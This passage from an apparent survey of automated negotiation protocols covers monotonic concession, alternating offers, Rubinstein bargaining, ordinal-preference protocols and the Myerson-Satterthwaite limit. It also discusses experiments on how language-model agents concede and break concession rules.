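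As in the two-agent case, agents that know enough to use any of these rules can skip the rounds of concessions. Endriss finds that the one-step protocol, which adopts the proposal with the highest product of utilities, remains stable and efficient with more than two agents.

### One-to-many negotiation and private preferences

Scafeş and Bădică, in *Complex negotiations in multi-agent systems*, distinguish one-to-many negotiation, where one party has a special role, such as a manager bargaining with several contractors, from many-to-many negotiation, where all parties have the same privileges. Badica and Scafes (2009), in *One-to-Many Monotonic Concession Negotiation Protocol*, adapted the definitions of agreement and concession to one-to-many negotiation, analyzed the resulting protocol and discussed strategies based on Zeuthen's.

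This structure can make the definition easier, because the ordinary other-side test applies to a contractor's offer if it affects only the manager. The difficulty remains when the manager makes an offer to all the contractors together. Scafeş and Bădică also object that monotonic concession protocols require agents to know each other's preferences, which they consider undesirable among competitors.

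Endriss left a full game-theoretic analysis of multilateral strategies to others. Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2013), in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, analyze a related case in which agents take turns and know only their own utilities. Each agent steadily lowers the utility it demands for itself, much as the egocentric criterion requires. It then proposes the deal that gives it this utility and is closest to a weighted average of everyone's latest offers.

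Zheng and colleagues prove that the agents eventually agree if some range of deals is acceptable to all of them and each keeps lowering its demands toward the least it would accept. The proof assumes that intermediate deals are possible and that each agent prefers a compromise between two equally good deals to either of them, so it does not cover a choice among a few indivisible options, such as the parking space.

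Zheng and colleagues give agents a reason to concede by making each agent's concessions depend on those of the others. Each agent compares the last two offers from every other agent, measures how much better each newer offer is for itself, and concedes by the smallest of these improvements. If one agent stops conceding, the others stop too. In a simulation with five agents, one stopped early and the negotiation failed, although deals acceptable to everyone existed. The risk of such a failure discourages agents from refusing to concede, but an agent may also mistake a concession aimed at another agent for a refusal.

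In further simulations, where the agents conceded on a time-based schedule, the average number of rounds rose only from 72 with two agents to 97 with nine. The agents obtained 88–93% of the joint utility of the Nash solution.

### Taking turns instead

Multi-party alternating offers protocols do not need a definition of concession. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) formally defines the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which agents take turns in a fixed order. The first agent makes an offer. Each agent after that may accept the current offer, replace it with another or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other agents have accepted it in succession.

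In the table where Pareto concessions deadlocked, agent 1 might open with x2 and agent 2 might replace it with x3. If agent 3 accepts x3 and agent 1 then accepts it to avoid conflict, the negotiation ends without anyone having to establish whether x3 was a concession. Aydoğan and colleagues say their protocols regulate when agents bid, not what they bid, so an agent needs to know only its own preferences.

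Festen (2018), in *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, lists three fairness conditions that a protocol's design should preserve: every party can make its own offers, every party receives the same information about other offers, and every party can reject any offer. These conditions concern the parties' opportunities, so an observer can check them without knowing anyone's utilities. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe the stacked protocol as the most widely adopted one for negotiations among more than two agents.

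The drawback is that the rules do not push the agents toward agreement. Agents may repeat their offers or make less generous ones indefinitely, so only a deadline or a walkout guarantees an end. Each new offer also replaces the previous one, even if the agents who have not yet had their turn would have accepted the earlier offer.

Aydoğan and colleagues compared the stacked protocol with one in which every agent makes an offer and all of them then vote on each offer. In three-party negotiations with a three-minute limit, the stacked protocol produced a higher average total utility in all ten scenarios. All the agents used the same simple strategy of conceding over time, and the voting protocol allowed only about 3,000 rounds, compared with 15,000 under the stacked protocol. The difference in utility may therefore reflect the time limit more than the value of voting. Festen later tested agents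 from the negotiation competitions under the stacked protocol and a voting protocol and found, against expectations, that the voting protocol suited them better.

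## Enforcing the rule, and when to allow withdrawals

A ban on taking back concessions matters only if breaking it has a consequence. When the agents are programs, the software that carries their messages can reject an illegal offer, correct it, or deliver it and record the violation. Choosing among these is hard because agents often break the rule by accident, and both sides sometimes gain when an agent can withdraw a concession.

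### Rejecting, correcting and recording

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe a checking program that sits between two language-model agents. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error, and the other agent never sees it. If a message only looks like a mistake, the program forwards it with a note attached. It also logs every message and the result of every check.

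The program flags an offer as a likely mistake if it is worse for its sender than the sender's previous offer. Under the own-side test, such an offer is a concession. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote their rules for alternating offers, where nobody has to concede, so a designer who reused them for a monotonic concession protocol would have to remove this check.

In their experiment, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other. Each condition had 30 negotiations. When a small Llama model played both sides, checking its messages raised the average joint value from 75.8% to 78.2% of the maximum and cut the standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. With a larger Llama model, the average fell from 83.5% to 82.8%, and the standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

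A program that rejects illegal offers also needs a limit on retries. Otherwise, an agent can stall the negotiation by repeatedly sending them, without refusing to concede. After a set number of attempts, the program could treat the agent as having refused.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct illegal offers instead. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, tests language models in price bargaining against a simulated opponent. The simulator calculates the opponent's next price, adds random noise and moves any illegal result to the nearest legal price. If a simulated seller last asked for $80 and the noise pushes its next price up to $83, it asks for $80 again.

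Correction lets the negotiation continue, but it replaces a retreat with a repeat of the agent's previous offer. Under a monotonic concession protocol, the negotiation ends in conflict if both agents repeat their offers in the same round. Correction is also harder with several issues, because finding the legal offer closest to the one the agent intended requires knowing the agent's preferences.

TERMS-Bench gives each language model the concession rule with its instructions and only counts violations afterward. That is enough for research, but in commerce, recording violations won't deter them unless they are also penalized.

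TERMS-Bench also needs a fallback for unreadable replies. The fallback accepts the opponent's standing offer if that is at least as good for the model as no deal. Otherwise, it offers the model's reservation price, the worst price the model could accept. A designer should not copy this fallback into a strictly enforced protocol, because one unreadable reply could commit the agent to its reservation price and prevent it from asking for a better price later.

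### How violations arise without bad faith

A seller whose costs rise may have to break the rule or leave the negotiation. Suppose an item costs the seller $70 and the seller has come down to $85. If the cost then rises to $90, the seller loses money at $85 or anything lower. A buyer willing to pay $100 could still make a deal that benefits both sides, but only at a price between $90 and $100, which the rule forbids.

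Changing costs also make the own-side test ambiguous. Suppose the seller now asks for $95. It stood to gain $15 when it offered $85, and it would gain $5 at the new price. If the rule compares those two gains, the higher price counts as a concession, although it is $10 worse for the buyer. If the rule values both offers at the current cost, $85 is worth −$5 to the seller and $95 is worth $5, so the move is illegal. The rule should therefore value both offers at the same moment or, when price is the only issue, compare the prices.

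An agent can also break the rule by combining two tactics that each obey it. Suppose a buyer averages the bid from a time schedule with the bid from a tactic that imitates the seller's concessions. In one round the schedule gives $16 and imitation gives $12, so equal weights produce a bid of $14. In the next round they give $17 and $12.50, but the buyer now puts three-quarters of the weight on imitation. The bid falls to $13.63, although the bids from both tactics rose. The buyer can prevent this by repeating its last bid whenever the new average is lower.

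When agents negotiate in free text, it may be unclear what they have offered. A buyer might write that it could perhaps manage $14 for delivery by Friday, and then bid $12. The buyer has withdrawn a concession if the remark about $14 was an offer, but not if it was a question.

Software can misread even an acceptance. Albayaydh and Zhao reread three negotiations their program had classed as failures and found that the agents had reached agreement in two of them. In one, an agent never used the required word "ACCEPT", and in the other, an agent put it on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In the third negotiation, an agent added the word to its own counterproposal. TERMS-Bench avoids most of these errors by requiring a separate field for the price, so the rule applies only to the number in that field.

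### A formula that retracts its own offers

A formula that responds to the market can also cause violations. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) studies freight brokers, who hire trucking companies (carriers) and try to pay them as little as possible. A pricing model gives the broker a minimum rate and a target for each load, and may revise the target during the negotiation. In 2026, for example, diesel futures rose 14% in one day when shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped.

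The broker's offers rise from the minimum toward the target on the kind of schedule described earlier, covering a share (t/T)^(1/β) of the gap by round t of T. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target, so the broker concedes early when the gap is small and late when it is large.

Suppose the minimum is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3%, so β is 1 and the broker offers $2,018 in round 3. The pricing model then raises the target to $2,180, which widens the gap to 9% and lowers β to 1/3. In round 4, the formula gives $2,000 + $180 × 0.4³, or about $2,012. The broker can now pay more, but its offer falls because the lower β delays its concessions.

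Nguyen and colleagues solve this by finding the position on the new curve that matches the last offer and resuming from there. The last offer was $18 above the minimum, which is a tenth of the new range, and the new curve reaches that level at position 4.64. Rounding up to 5 gives an offer of $2,022.50 in round 4. In round 5, the broker moves to position 6 and offers about $2,039. If the target falls below the last offer, the broker repeats that offer. Its offers therefore never fall, however often the target changes.

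Tests of the method covered 105,000 simulated negotiations with five kinds of carrier, and the target changed during every negotiation. When the broker reaches a deal, its savings are the share it keeps of the range between the highest and lowest acceptable rates.

| Broker's strategy | Agreement rate | Savings | Retractions per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β of 0.6 | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.074 |
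| Fixed β of 1 | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.165 |
| Fixed β of 2 | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.262 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional extra concessions | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0 |
| Anchor-and-resume | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0 |

The new method eliminated retractions, but it had the lowest agreement rate. It saved as much per deal as the schedule with a fixed β of 1 but reached agreement 3.3 percentage points less often. The two strategies differ in how fast they concede, so the rule against retraction may not explain the whole gap. In 3.2% of negotiations, the target fell and the broker had to hold its offer. Only 29.7% of those negotiations ended in agreement.

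Nguyen and colleagues justify the rule by saying that carriers interpret a retraction as bad faith. Their main experiment does not test this, because none of the scripted carriers walks away in response to a retraction. The table therefore shows some of the rule's possible disadvantages but does not measure the goodwill it is supposed to protect.

GPT-OSS 20B, a language model that set prices without the formula, retracted offers an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, which its instructions did not forbid. It reached agreement in 69.6% of cases, against 64.4% for anchor-and-resume in the same test, though this difference could be due to chance. It saved less per deal (0.642 against 0.690). In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the formula sets the price and a language model only puts it into words, so neither a model error nor a manipulative message from a carrier can cause a retraction.

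### How language models concede

In TERMS-Bench, 13 language models each played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The simulated opponent's limit, urgency and attitude varied and stayed hidden from the model. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides.

Eleven of the models reached agreement in more than 97% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. Their average share of the available gain varied far more, from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, got only 0.19, less than the 0.27 for a simple program that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

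The main violation rate covers prices out of bounds, offers worse than the model's own limit and invalid actions. Seven models had no such violations, and Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, at 2.06% of negotiations. Zhang and colleagues count breaches of the concession rule separately because they consider them less serious, so a model with a rate of zero may still have taken back concessions. The results also cannot show whether the rule helps or hurts negotiators, because it applied in every negotiation.

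The rule makes conceding too much more harmful, because a model that obeys it cannot later recover what it gave away. All 13 models obtained less when the opponent's messages gave reliable clues to its attitude than when the messages were neutral, although for four of them the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to pressure.

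*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of concessions by people and by four small OpenAI models. Buyer and seller negotiated over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the human data came from an earlier study. Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and calculated a rigidity index from it. An index near 1 means the negotiator made most of its concessions in a short burst, and one near 0 means it conceded steadily.

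| Negotiator | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

People settled at the midpoint, while the models' prices were closer to the seller's limit, partly because three of the models often disclosed their limit early when selling, against their instructions. Model buyers conceded more steadily than human buyers, which would suit a monotonic concession protocol better.

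However, the fitted curve can move in only one direction, so the method treats any withdrawal as noise and can't show how often people or models take back concessions. The negotiations also averaged only five or six turns, which is little data for fitting a curve with four parameters. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but their sample was too narrow to show this. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini obtained little more than a third as much as the next-worst model.

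### The case for allowing withdrawals

Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva argue in *Non Monotonic Offers Bargaining Protocol* that a ban on withdrawals can hurt both sides when valuations change. In their example, a buyer wants a forecast of stock prices, which is worth most when the market opens and nothing after it closes. The buyer's bids rise while its valuation falls. Once its bid reaches its valuation, the buyer cannot make another legal bid without overpaying, and the negotiation breaks down. If the buyer could lower its bid, it could keep negotiating until the seller's price came down.

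In their model, a buyer with valuation B chooses its bid x to maximise

(1 − q) × [p(x) × (B − x) + γ × (1 − p(x)) × G]

Here q is the probability that the seller breaks off the negotiation, p(x) is the probability that the seller accepts the bid, G is the gain the buyer expects from continuing, and γ is the weight the buyer gives to that later gain. A higher bid is more likely to succeed but yields less if it does. When B falls, the best bid may fall too, but the concession rule prevents the buyer from lowering its bid. An agent that can both raise and lower its offers can do everything a restricted agent can, so Winoto and colleagues conclude that it never does worse.

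They also simulated bargaining in which both sides' valuations rose over time. The seller's valuation, the lowest price it would accept, started between $50 and $85 and ended at $100, as did the buyer's. Both sides conceded by random amounts.

| Seller's behavior | Average combined gain | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never raises its price, and never asks for less than $100 | 6.66 | 94.9% |
| Never raises its price, but may ask for anything above its current valuation | 7.10 | 80.4% |
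| Raises its price only when its valuation overtakes it | 10.05 | 97.9% |
| Also raises its price at random 10% of the time | 10.11 | 93.3% |

In a second set of simulations, most agents reacted to each other's moves, for example by matching concessions. Allowing withdrawals raised the average combined gain from 8.37 to 9.62 and the agreement rate from 65% to 100%.

These effects are large, but the design favors withdrawals. If a seller's valuation rose above its price, the seller could not reopen the negotiation, which counted as a breakdown. Because both valuations ended at $100, a seller who could keep adjusting its price would almost always find a deal by the deadline. Winoto (2007), in *Modified Bargaining Protocols for Automated Negotiation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise assumes that agents' potential gains from a deal shrink over time. The results provide little evidence about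 negotiations in which valuations stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the 2005 journal version of the work found that the advantage shrinks as agents become less rational. The simulations above do not show such a simple trend. Agents that conceded at random gained about 3 from withdrawals, while those that mostly reacted to each other gained 1.25. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so they do not cleanly test the effect of rationality.

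### What an offer is worth if the agent can withdraw it

The argument that more freedom never hurts assumes that the other side behaves the same way whether or not bids can be withdrawn. In Winoto and colleagues' model, the chance that a seller accepts a bid does not depend on the buyer's earlier bids. But a seller that knows bids can fall has reason to respond to them differently. Suppose a buyer raises its bid from $10 to $14, the seller comes down from $20 to $16 in return, and the buyer then goes back to $10. The seller has conceded $4 and received nothing for it. A seller that expects this will not match the buyer's concession.

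Withdrawals also create a new way to apply pressure. Some of the simulated agents accept an offer when they expect the next one to be worse. A buyer of this kind that values an item at $100 and plans to bid $80 next will pay $90 now if it thinks the seller will raise the price next. The sellers in the last row of the table raised their prices at random to exploit such buyers. This added only 0.06 to the average combined gain and cut the agreement rate by 4.6 percentage points.

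Winoto and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawals may backfire with three kinds of agent: those that change their offers arbitrarily, those that use withdrawals to threaten or mislead, and those that take a withdrawal as a sign that the other side isn't serious and leave.

A ban on withdrawals has its own strategic drawback, because it can reward waiting. If an offer can only improve, the other side loses little by letting it stand. Winoto and colleagues describe a buyer whose deadline is earlier than the seller's. Under the concession rule, the seller's best strategy is to wait for that deadline and then accept any profitable bid. If withdrawals are allowed, the buyer can start with a high bid and lower it as its valuation falls, which gives the seller a reason to accept early. The concession rule alone does not discourage waiting, but a full monotonic concession protocol does, through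 the threat of conflict after a round without concessions.

Most of the benefit in the simulations came from letting a seller raise its price only when its valuation had risen above that price. Other agents usually cannot see that valuation, so a seller could falsely claim that its costs had risen. A designer can avoid relying on such claims by tying withdrawals to public information. For example, the rule could apply to a carrier's price minus the cost of fuel. Suppose a carrier asks for $2,400 when fuel for the trip costs $800. If the price of diesel then rises by 14%, the fuel costs $112 more. A new price of $2,480 would be $80 higher but would leave the carrier $32 less after fuel, so it would count as a concession. The broker could check this from the published price of diesel and an agreed amount of fuel.

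## Alternating offers when preferences are known

Under alternating offers, agents may take back any concession, so no concession rule pushes them to settle. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, they settle because delay leaves them worse off. Both agents know each other's preferences, as with the Zeuthen strategy, but the two approaches can divide the same gains very differently.

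### Rubinstein's model

Two agents are dividing a sum of money of size 1. Agent 1 proposes a division and agent 2 accepts or refuses. If agent 2 refuses, a period passes and agent 2 makes a counteroffer, and so on until one of them accepts. There is no time limit, so the agents could disagree forever (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*).

An agent's utility is its share multiplied by a discount factor δ for every period that passes. If δ is 0.9, half the money in the next round is worth as much as 0.45 of it now. A patient agent has a δ close to 1.

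Stability in the sense used so far does not determine the division. Agent 1 could plan to hold out for 80% forever, and agent 2's best reply would be to give in at once. But the threat is empty, because if agent 2 offered 79%, agent 1 would do better to accept than to wait a round for 80%, which is worth only 72% now. Rubinstein therefore looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply from every point in the negotiation, including points it never reaches.

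### Reasoning backward

*Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023) builds up to the unlimited negotiation from shorter ones. Suppose both agents have a δ of 0.9. With one round, agent 1 can demand everything, because agent 2 gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, agent 2 could take everything in the second, which is worth 0.9 now, so agent 1 has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. With three rounds, agent 2 would keep only 0.1 in the second, which is worth 0.09 now, so agent 1 keeps 0.91.

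With further rounds, agent 1's share goes to 18%, then 84%, and the swings keep shrinking. With 50 rounds agent 1 gets 52.4%, and with 51 it gets 52.9%.

When there is no last round, the negotiation looks the same each time an agent's turn comes round again. Let x be the share agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share agent 2 keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless:

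1 − x = δ2 × y

1 − y = δ1 × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, agent 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. If agent 1's discount factor is 0.95 instead, it gets 0.1/0.145, or 69%. Agent 2 accepts the first offer in both cases.

This derivation assumes that each agent always makes the same proposal. Binmore and colleagues give a proof by Shaked and Sutton that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. A proposer can never keep more than 1, so a responder can expect at most 0.9 from refusing, and the proposer can always keep at least 0.1. The responder can therefore expect at least 0.09 from refusing, which limits the proposer to 0.91. That limit guarantees the proposer at least 0.18. As this reasoning is repeated, the upper and lower limits on the proposer's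 share converge to 0.526, so no other equilibrium exists.

### When offers follow each other quickly

If both agents are equally patient, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + δ). Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, notes that the advantage of moving first disappears as δ approaches 1. The outcome is then an even split. The Zeuthen strategy gives the same split when each agent's utility equals its share, and it does so however patient the agents are, because it does not depend on time.

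*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) uses two models to explain how alternating offers relate to the Nash bargaining solution. In the first, the agents dislike waiting. In the second, they do not mind waiting, but each refusal may end the negotiation. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the loss from waiting another round, or the risk that a refusal ends the negotiation, becomes negligible.

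The version with a risk of breakdown is easier to follow. Let p be the chance that a refusal ends the negotiation, leaving both agents with 0. Agent 1's proposal gives the agents utilities a1 and a2, and agent 2's gives them b1 and b2. Each proposal leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing, so b1 = (1 − p)a1 and a2 = (1 − p)b2. It follows that

a1 × a2 = (1 − p) × a1 × b2 = b1 × b2

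The two proposals have the same Nash product, and the deal with the highest Nash product lies between them. As p shrinks, both proposals move toward that deal.

For example, suppose agent 2's utility equals its share, but agent 1 is more cautious and its utility is the square root of its share. The Nash product is highest when agent 1 gets a third. If p is 10%, agent 1 gets 36.9% when it proposes first and 29.9% when agent 2 does. If p is 1%, these shares are 33.7% and 33.0%.

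When delay is what pushes the agents to agree, their weights can differ. If r1 and r2 are the rates at which the agents discount the future, the outcome approaches the deal that maximizes

u1^(1/r1) × u2^(1/r2)

Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9 per day correspond to discount rates of 0.051 and 0.105, so agent 1 has about twice agent 2's weight. With one offer a day, agent 1 gets 69.0% if it goes first and 65.5% if it goes second. With one offer an hour, it gets 67.3% if it goes first and 67.2% if it goes second.

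Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that when agents already lose from delay, adding a common risk of breakdown brings the weights closer to equality. In the example, a 1% risk each hour would cut agent 1's share to about 54%, if breakdown leaves both agents with nothing. The ordinary Nash product, and with it the Zeuthen strategy, therefore suits agents who mainly fear breakdown. Where one side can wait longer, it leaves out that patience, which is the side's main source of strength.

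### The two protocols compared

| | Monotonic concession with the Zeuthen strategy | Rubinstein's alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| What makes agents settle | Fear of conflict | Cost of delay |
| Division if utility equals share | 50% each | 52.6% to the first proposer if both have a δ of 0.9 |
| First-mover advantage | None, since offers are simultaneous | Yes, but it shrinks as offers speed up |
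| Rounds | Often many | One |
| Stability | Stable except when deals tie in the last round; lopsided equilibria also exist | One subgame-perfect equilibrium if the agents can divide the gains finely |
| Knowledge required | Both agents' utilities | Both agents' utilities and discount factors |

Fully informed agents could also use the one-step protocol, so finishing in a single round is less of an advantage for Rubinstein's model than it seems. The stronger argument for the model is that it doesn't require Harsanyi's symmetry postulate to choose among equilibria.

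The protocols also treat alternatives outside the negotiation differently. Suppose agent 2 could get 0.4 from somebody else and agent 1 could get nothing. If conflict means that agent 2 takes this alternative, the Zeuthen strategy splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, and agent 2 gets 0.7. Under alternating offers with a δ of 0.9, agent 2 still gets the 0.474 it would have got without the alternative, because leaving for 0.4 would make it worse off and so it can't credibly threaten to leave. If the alternative were worth 0.6, the threat would be credible, but agent 2 would get only 0.6, compared with 0.8 under the Zeuthen strategy.

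Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report this result from work with Shaked and Sutton. It assumes that an agent can leave only after refusing an offer. If an agent can instead leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a "take it or leave it" offer works.

### Where the single equilibrium disappears

Rubinstein's result depends on agents being able to make very small changes to their offers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that if two agents divide a dollar in whole cents and both have a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Waiting a round then costs an agent less than a cent, so it will wait rather than accept one cent less than it expects.

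The five-deal table, with deals d1 to d5 worth (10, 2), (9, 4), (7, 6), (5, 8) and (2, 9), has the same problem at a δ of only 0.95. Suppose both agents expect to agree on d1. Agent 2 could propose d2, but agent 1 would refuse, because 10 in the next round is worth 9.5 now and d2 is worth 9. Agent 2 may as well accept d1 immediately. The same reasoning supports each of the other four deals, so the model doesn't predict which one the agents will choose, whereas the Zeuthen strategy selects d3. Allowing lotteries between deals would fill the gaps between their payoffs and restore a single equilibrium, worth 6.67 to agent 1 and 6.33 to agent 2 if agent 1 goes first.

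The outcome also depends on how delay hurts the agents. Suppose they are dividing $100, and each round costs agent 1 a fixed $1 and agent 2 a fixed $2. Agent 1 gets the whole $100 if it goes first and $99 if agent 2 goes first. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and when the costs are small, some of them involve refused offers. With three agents who take turns and need unanimous consent, any division can be an equilibrium once δ is at least 1/2.

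### No concessions in equilibrium

In Rubinstein's equilibrium, neither agent concedes. Agent 1 demands 52.6% and agent 2 accepts. If agent 2 refused by mistake, agent 1 would demand 52.6% again on its next turn. Under a monotonic concession protocol, if both agents repeated their demands like this, the negotiation would end in conflict.

Real bargainers often concede gradually, which needs another explanation. The obvious candidate is private valuations, because an agent that doesn't know what the other will accept can learn from a refusal. Some models produce delay even with full information. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the agents' payoffs during a disagreement depend on a game they play in the meantime, and find that several equilibria can exist. In Rasmusen's model, if a breakdown only delays agreement, the agents split the gains exactly evenly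 but may take time to do so. Delay doesn't imply gradual concession, though, because an agent may hold out for several rounds and then settle all at once.

### Negotiating under time pressure

In Rubinstein's model both agents lose from delay, but in some negotiations one side gains from it. If agent 1 is using a machine that agent 2 is waiting for, agent 1 benefits from every extra hour of talks. Kraus and Wilkenfeld modelled a hostage crisis in which one side lost over time while the other gained up to a point. Either side could opt out, so even the side that gained from delay had a reason to settle before the other left.

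In *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995), Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin developed this approach for software agents that share resources or divide tasks. Their model covers complete and incomplete information, and agents that gain or lose over time. They report simple, stable strategies that lead to efficient agreements without delay.

### Alternating offers with rankings only

People can rank their options more easily than they can state their discount factors and utilities. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) studies a protocol by the economist Nejat Anbarci that needs only rankings. Two parties take turns proposing, and neither may repeat an offer either has made, so refusing an offer removes that option permanently. If only one option is left, they accept it, since both prefer any agreement to none.

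The number of options determines how many offers each party can refuse. With five options, each can refuse two offers before only one option is left, so neither has to accept either of its two worst. In the five-deal table, agent 1 can avoid d4 and d5 and agent 2 can avoid d1 and d2, which leaves d3.

In Hazon and colleagues' equilibrium strategy for fully informed parties, each party proposes an option in both parties' lower group if there is one, and otherwise the option the other party likes least. In the table, agent 1 offers d1, agent 2 offers d5, agent 1 offers d2 and agent 2 offers d4. Each refuses the other's offers, which leaves d3. The ban on repetition forces the agents to make these offers, although they look like a series of concessions.

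The result can also be found without negotiating, by comparing the parties' favorites, then their top two, then their top three, until the lists share an option. If they share two at once, the order of moves can decide between them. With only d1 to d4 available and agent 1 moving first, the result is d3. Agent 2 prefers d3 to d2, so moving first is a disadvantage in this case. Like any method based on rankings, this one can fail to select the deal with the highest Nash product.

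Parties that know nothing about each other's rankings have a safe strategy. Each party divides the remaining options into a lower-ranked group, which it can safely refuse, and a higher-ranked group. It proposes any option from the higher-ranked group and accepts only offers from that group. With seven options, this guarantees each party one of its top four. No strategy is best against every ranking the other party might have, but two safe strategies are in equilibrium if each party assumes the worst about the other's ranking.

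In the preprint, Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018) also show that a party can gain from being the only one who knows the other's preferences. Suppose agent 1 ranks five options a, b, c, d, e from best to worst, and agent 2 ranks them c, b, a, d, e. If both know these rankings, they end up with b. If only agent 1 knows them and agent 2 plays safe, agent 1 can offer a, which is in agent 2's top three, and agent 2 will accept.

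Hazon and colleagues tested the full-information case on 150 people recruited through computer science programs. The participants negotiated over which of seven cities to choose for a company retreat, and they saw both sides' rankings of the cities. Across ten scenarios, the two rankings varied from identical to exactly opposite. One hundred people negotiated in pairs, and the other 50 unknowingly faced a computer program that played the equilibrium strategy. Each group completed about 500 negotiations.

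| | Pairs of people | People against the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in the equilibrium outcome | 56% | 67% |
| Average number of offers | 2.2 | 4.7 |

In eight of the ten scenarios, people reached the equilibrium outcome more often than any other. But fewer than 20% of their offers matched the equilibrium strategy, under which a negotiation takes seven offers. People apparently spotted a reasonable compromise and proposed it early. Even when the two rankings were identical, though, 18 of 48 pairs failed to choose the city that both people liked best.

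In seven scenarios, the program did better than people in the same role, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in the ranking. It gained when people proposed their favorite city too soon. In one scenario, Buenos Aires was the participant's first choice, the program's second choice and the equilibrium outcome. About a quarter of participants proposed it on their first turn. By refusing, the program could rule out Buenos Aires permanently and steer the negotiation to its own favorite, London. Under the Zeuthen strategy, an agent opens with the deal it likes best, which is a mistake when a refused offer cannot be made again.

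## Alternating offers when valuations are private

Alternating offers can end with the first proposal when agents know each other's preferences. If each agent knows only its own valuation, a refusal may mean that the offer is too low or that the agent refusing it is bluffing. Because of this uncertainty, the agents lose some of the gains from trade under either protocol, and a 1983 theorem gives the smallest possible loss.

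### A limit on every protocol

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who can pay for it. Each knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw from a known interval. The draws are independent, any value in each interval is possible, and the intervals overlap. Both agents are risk neutral, and each one's utility is its money plus, if it holds the object, its valuation of the object.

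Under these assumptions, no bargaining rules can ensure at once that the agents trade whenever the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's, that neither agent expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own valuation, and that no outsider adds money.

Suppose a coordinator asks both agents for their valuations and orders a trade whenever the buyer's is higher. If the price rises with the buyer's report, the buyer will understate its valuation. The coordinator can prevent this by charging the buyer the lowest valuation it could have reported and still traded, which is the seller's valuation. By the same logic, the seller should receive the buyer's valuation. If the object is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, the buyer pays $50, the seller receives $80, and somebody else has to supply the missing $30. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,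 this subsidy averages $16.67, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

The theorem also covers negotiations with many rounds, by the revelation principle. For any protocol and any strategies in equilibrium under it, both agents could hand their strategies to a coordinator, who asks for their valuations, works out how the negotiation would have gone and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original negotiation by acting as if it had a different valuation, so the strategies would not have been in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every protocol therefore has the same outcome as some scheme in which the agents report honestly, and the limit applies to both alternating offers and monotonic concession. Delaying the trade does not avoid the limit either.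 If both agents discount the future at the same rate, a trade that comes so late that it is worth only 90% as much counts the same as a 90% chance of trading now.

A designer can still get efficient trade by giving up one of the other conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that needs no subsidy but leaves some agents expecting a loss once they know their own valuations. Two companies could both gain by committing to such a mechanism before they know what they will be trading.

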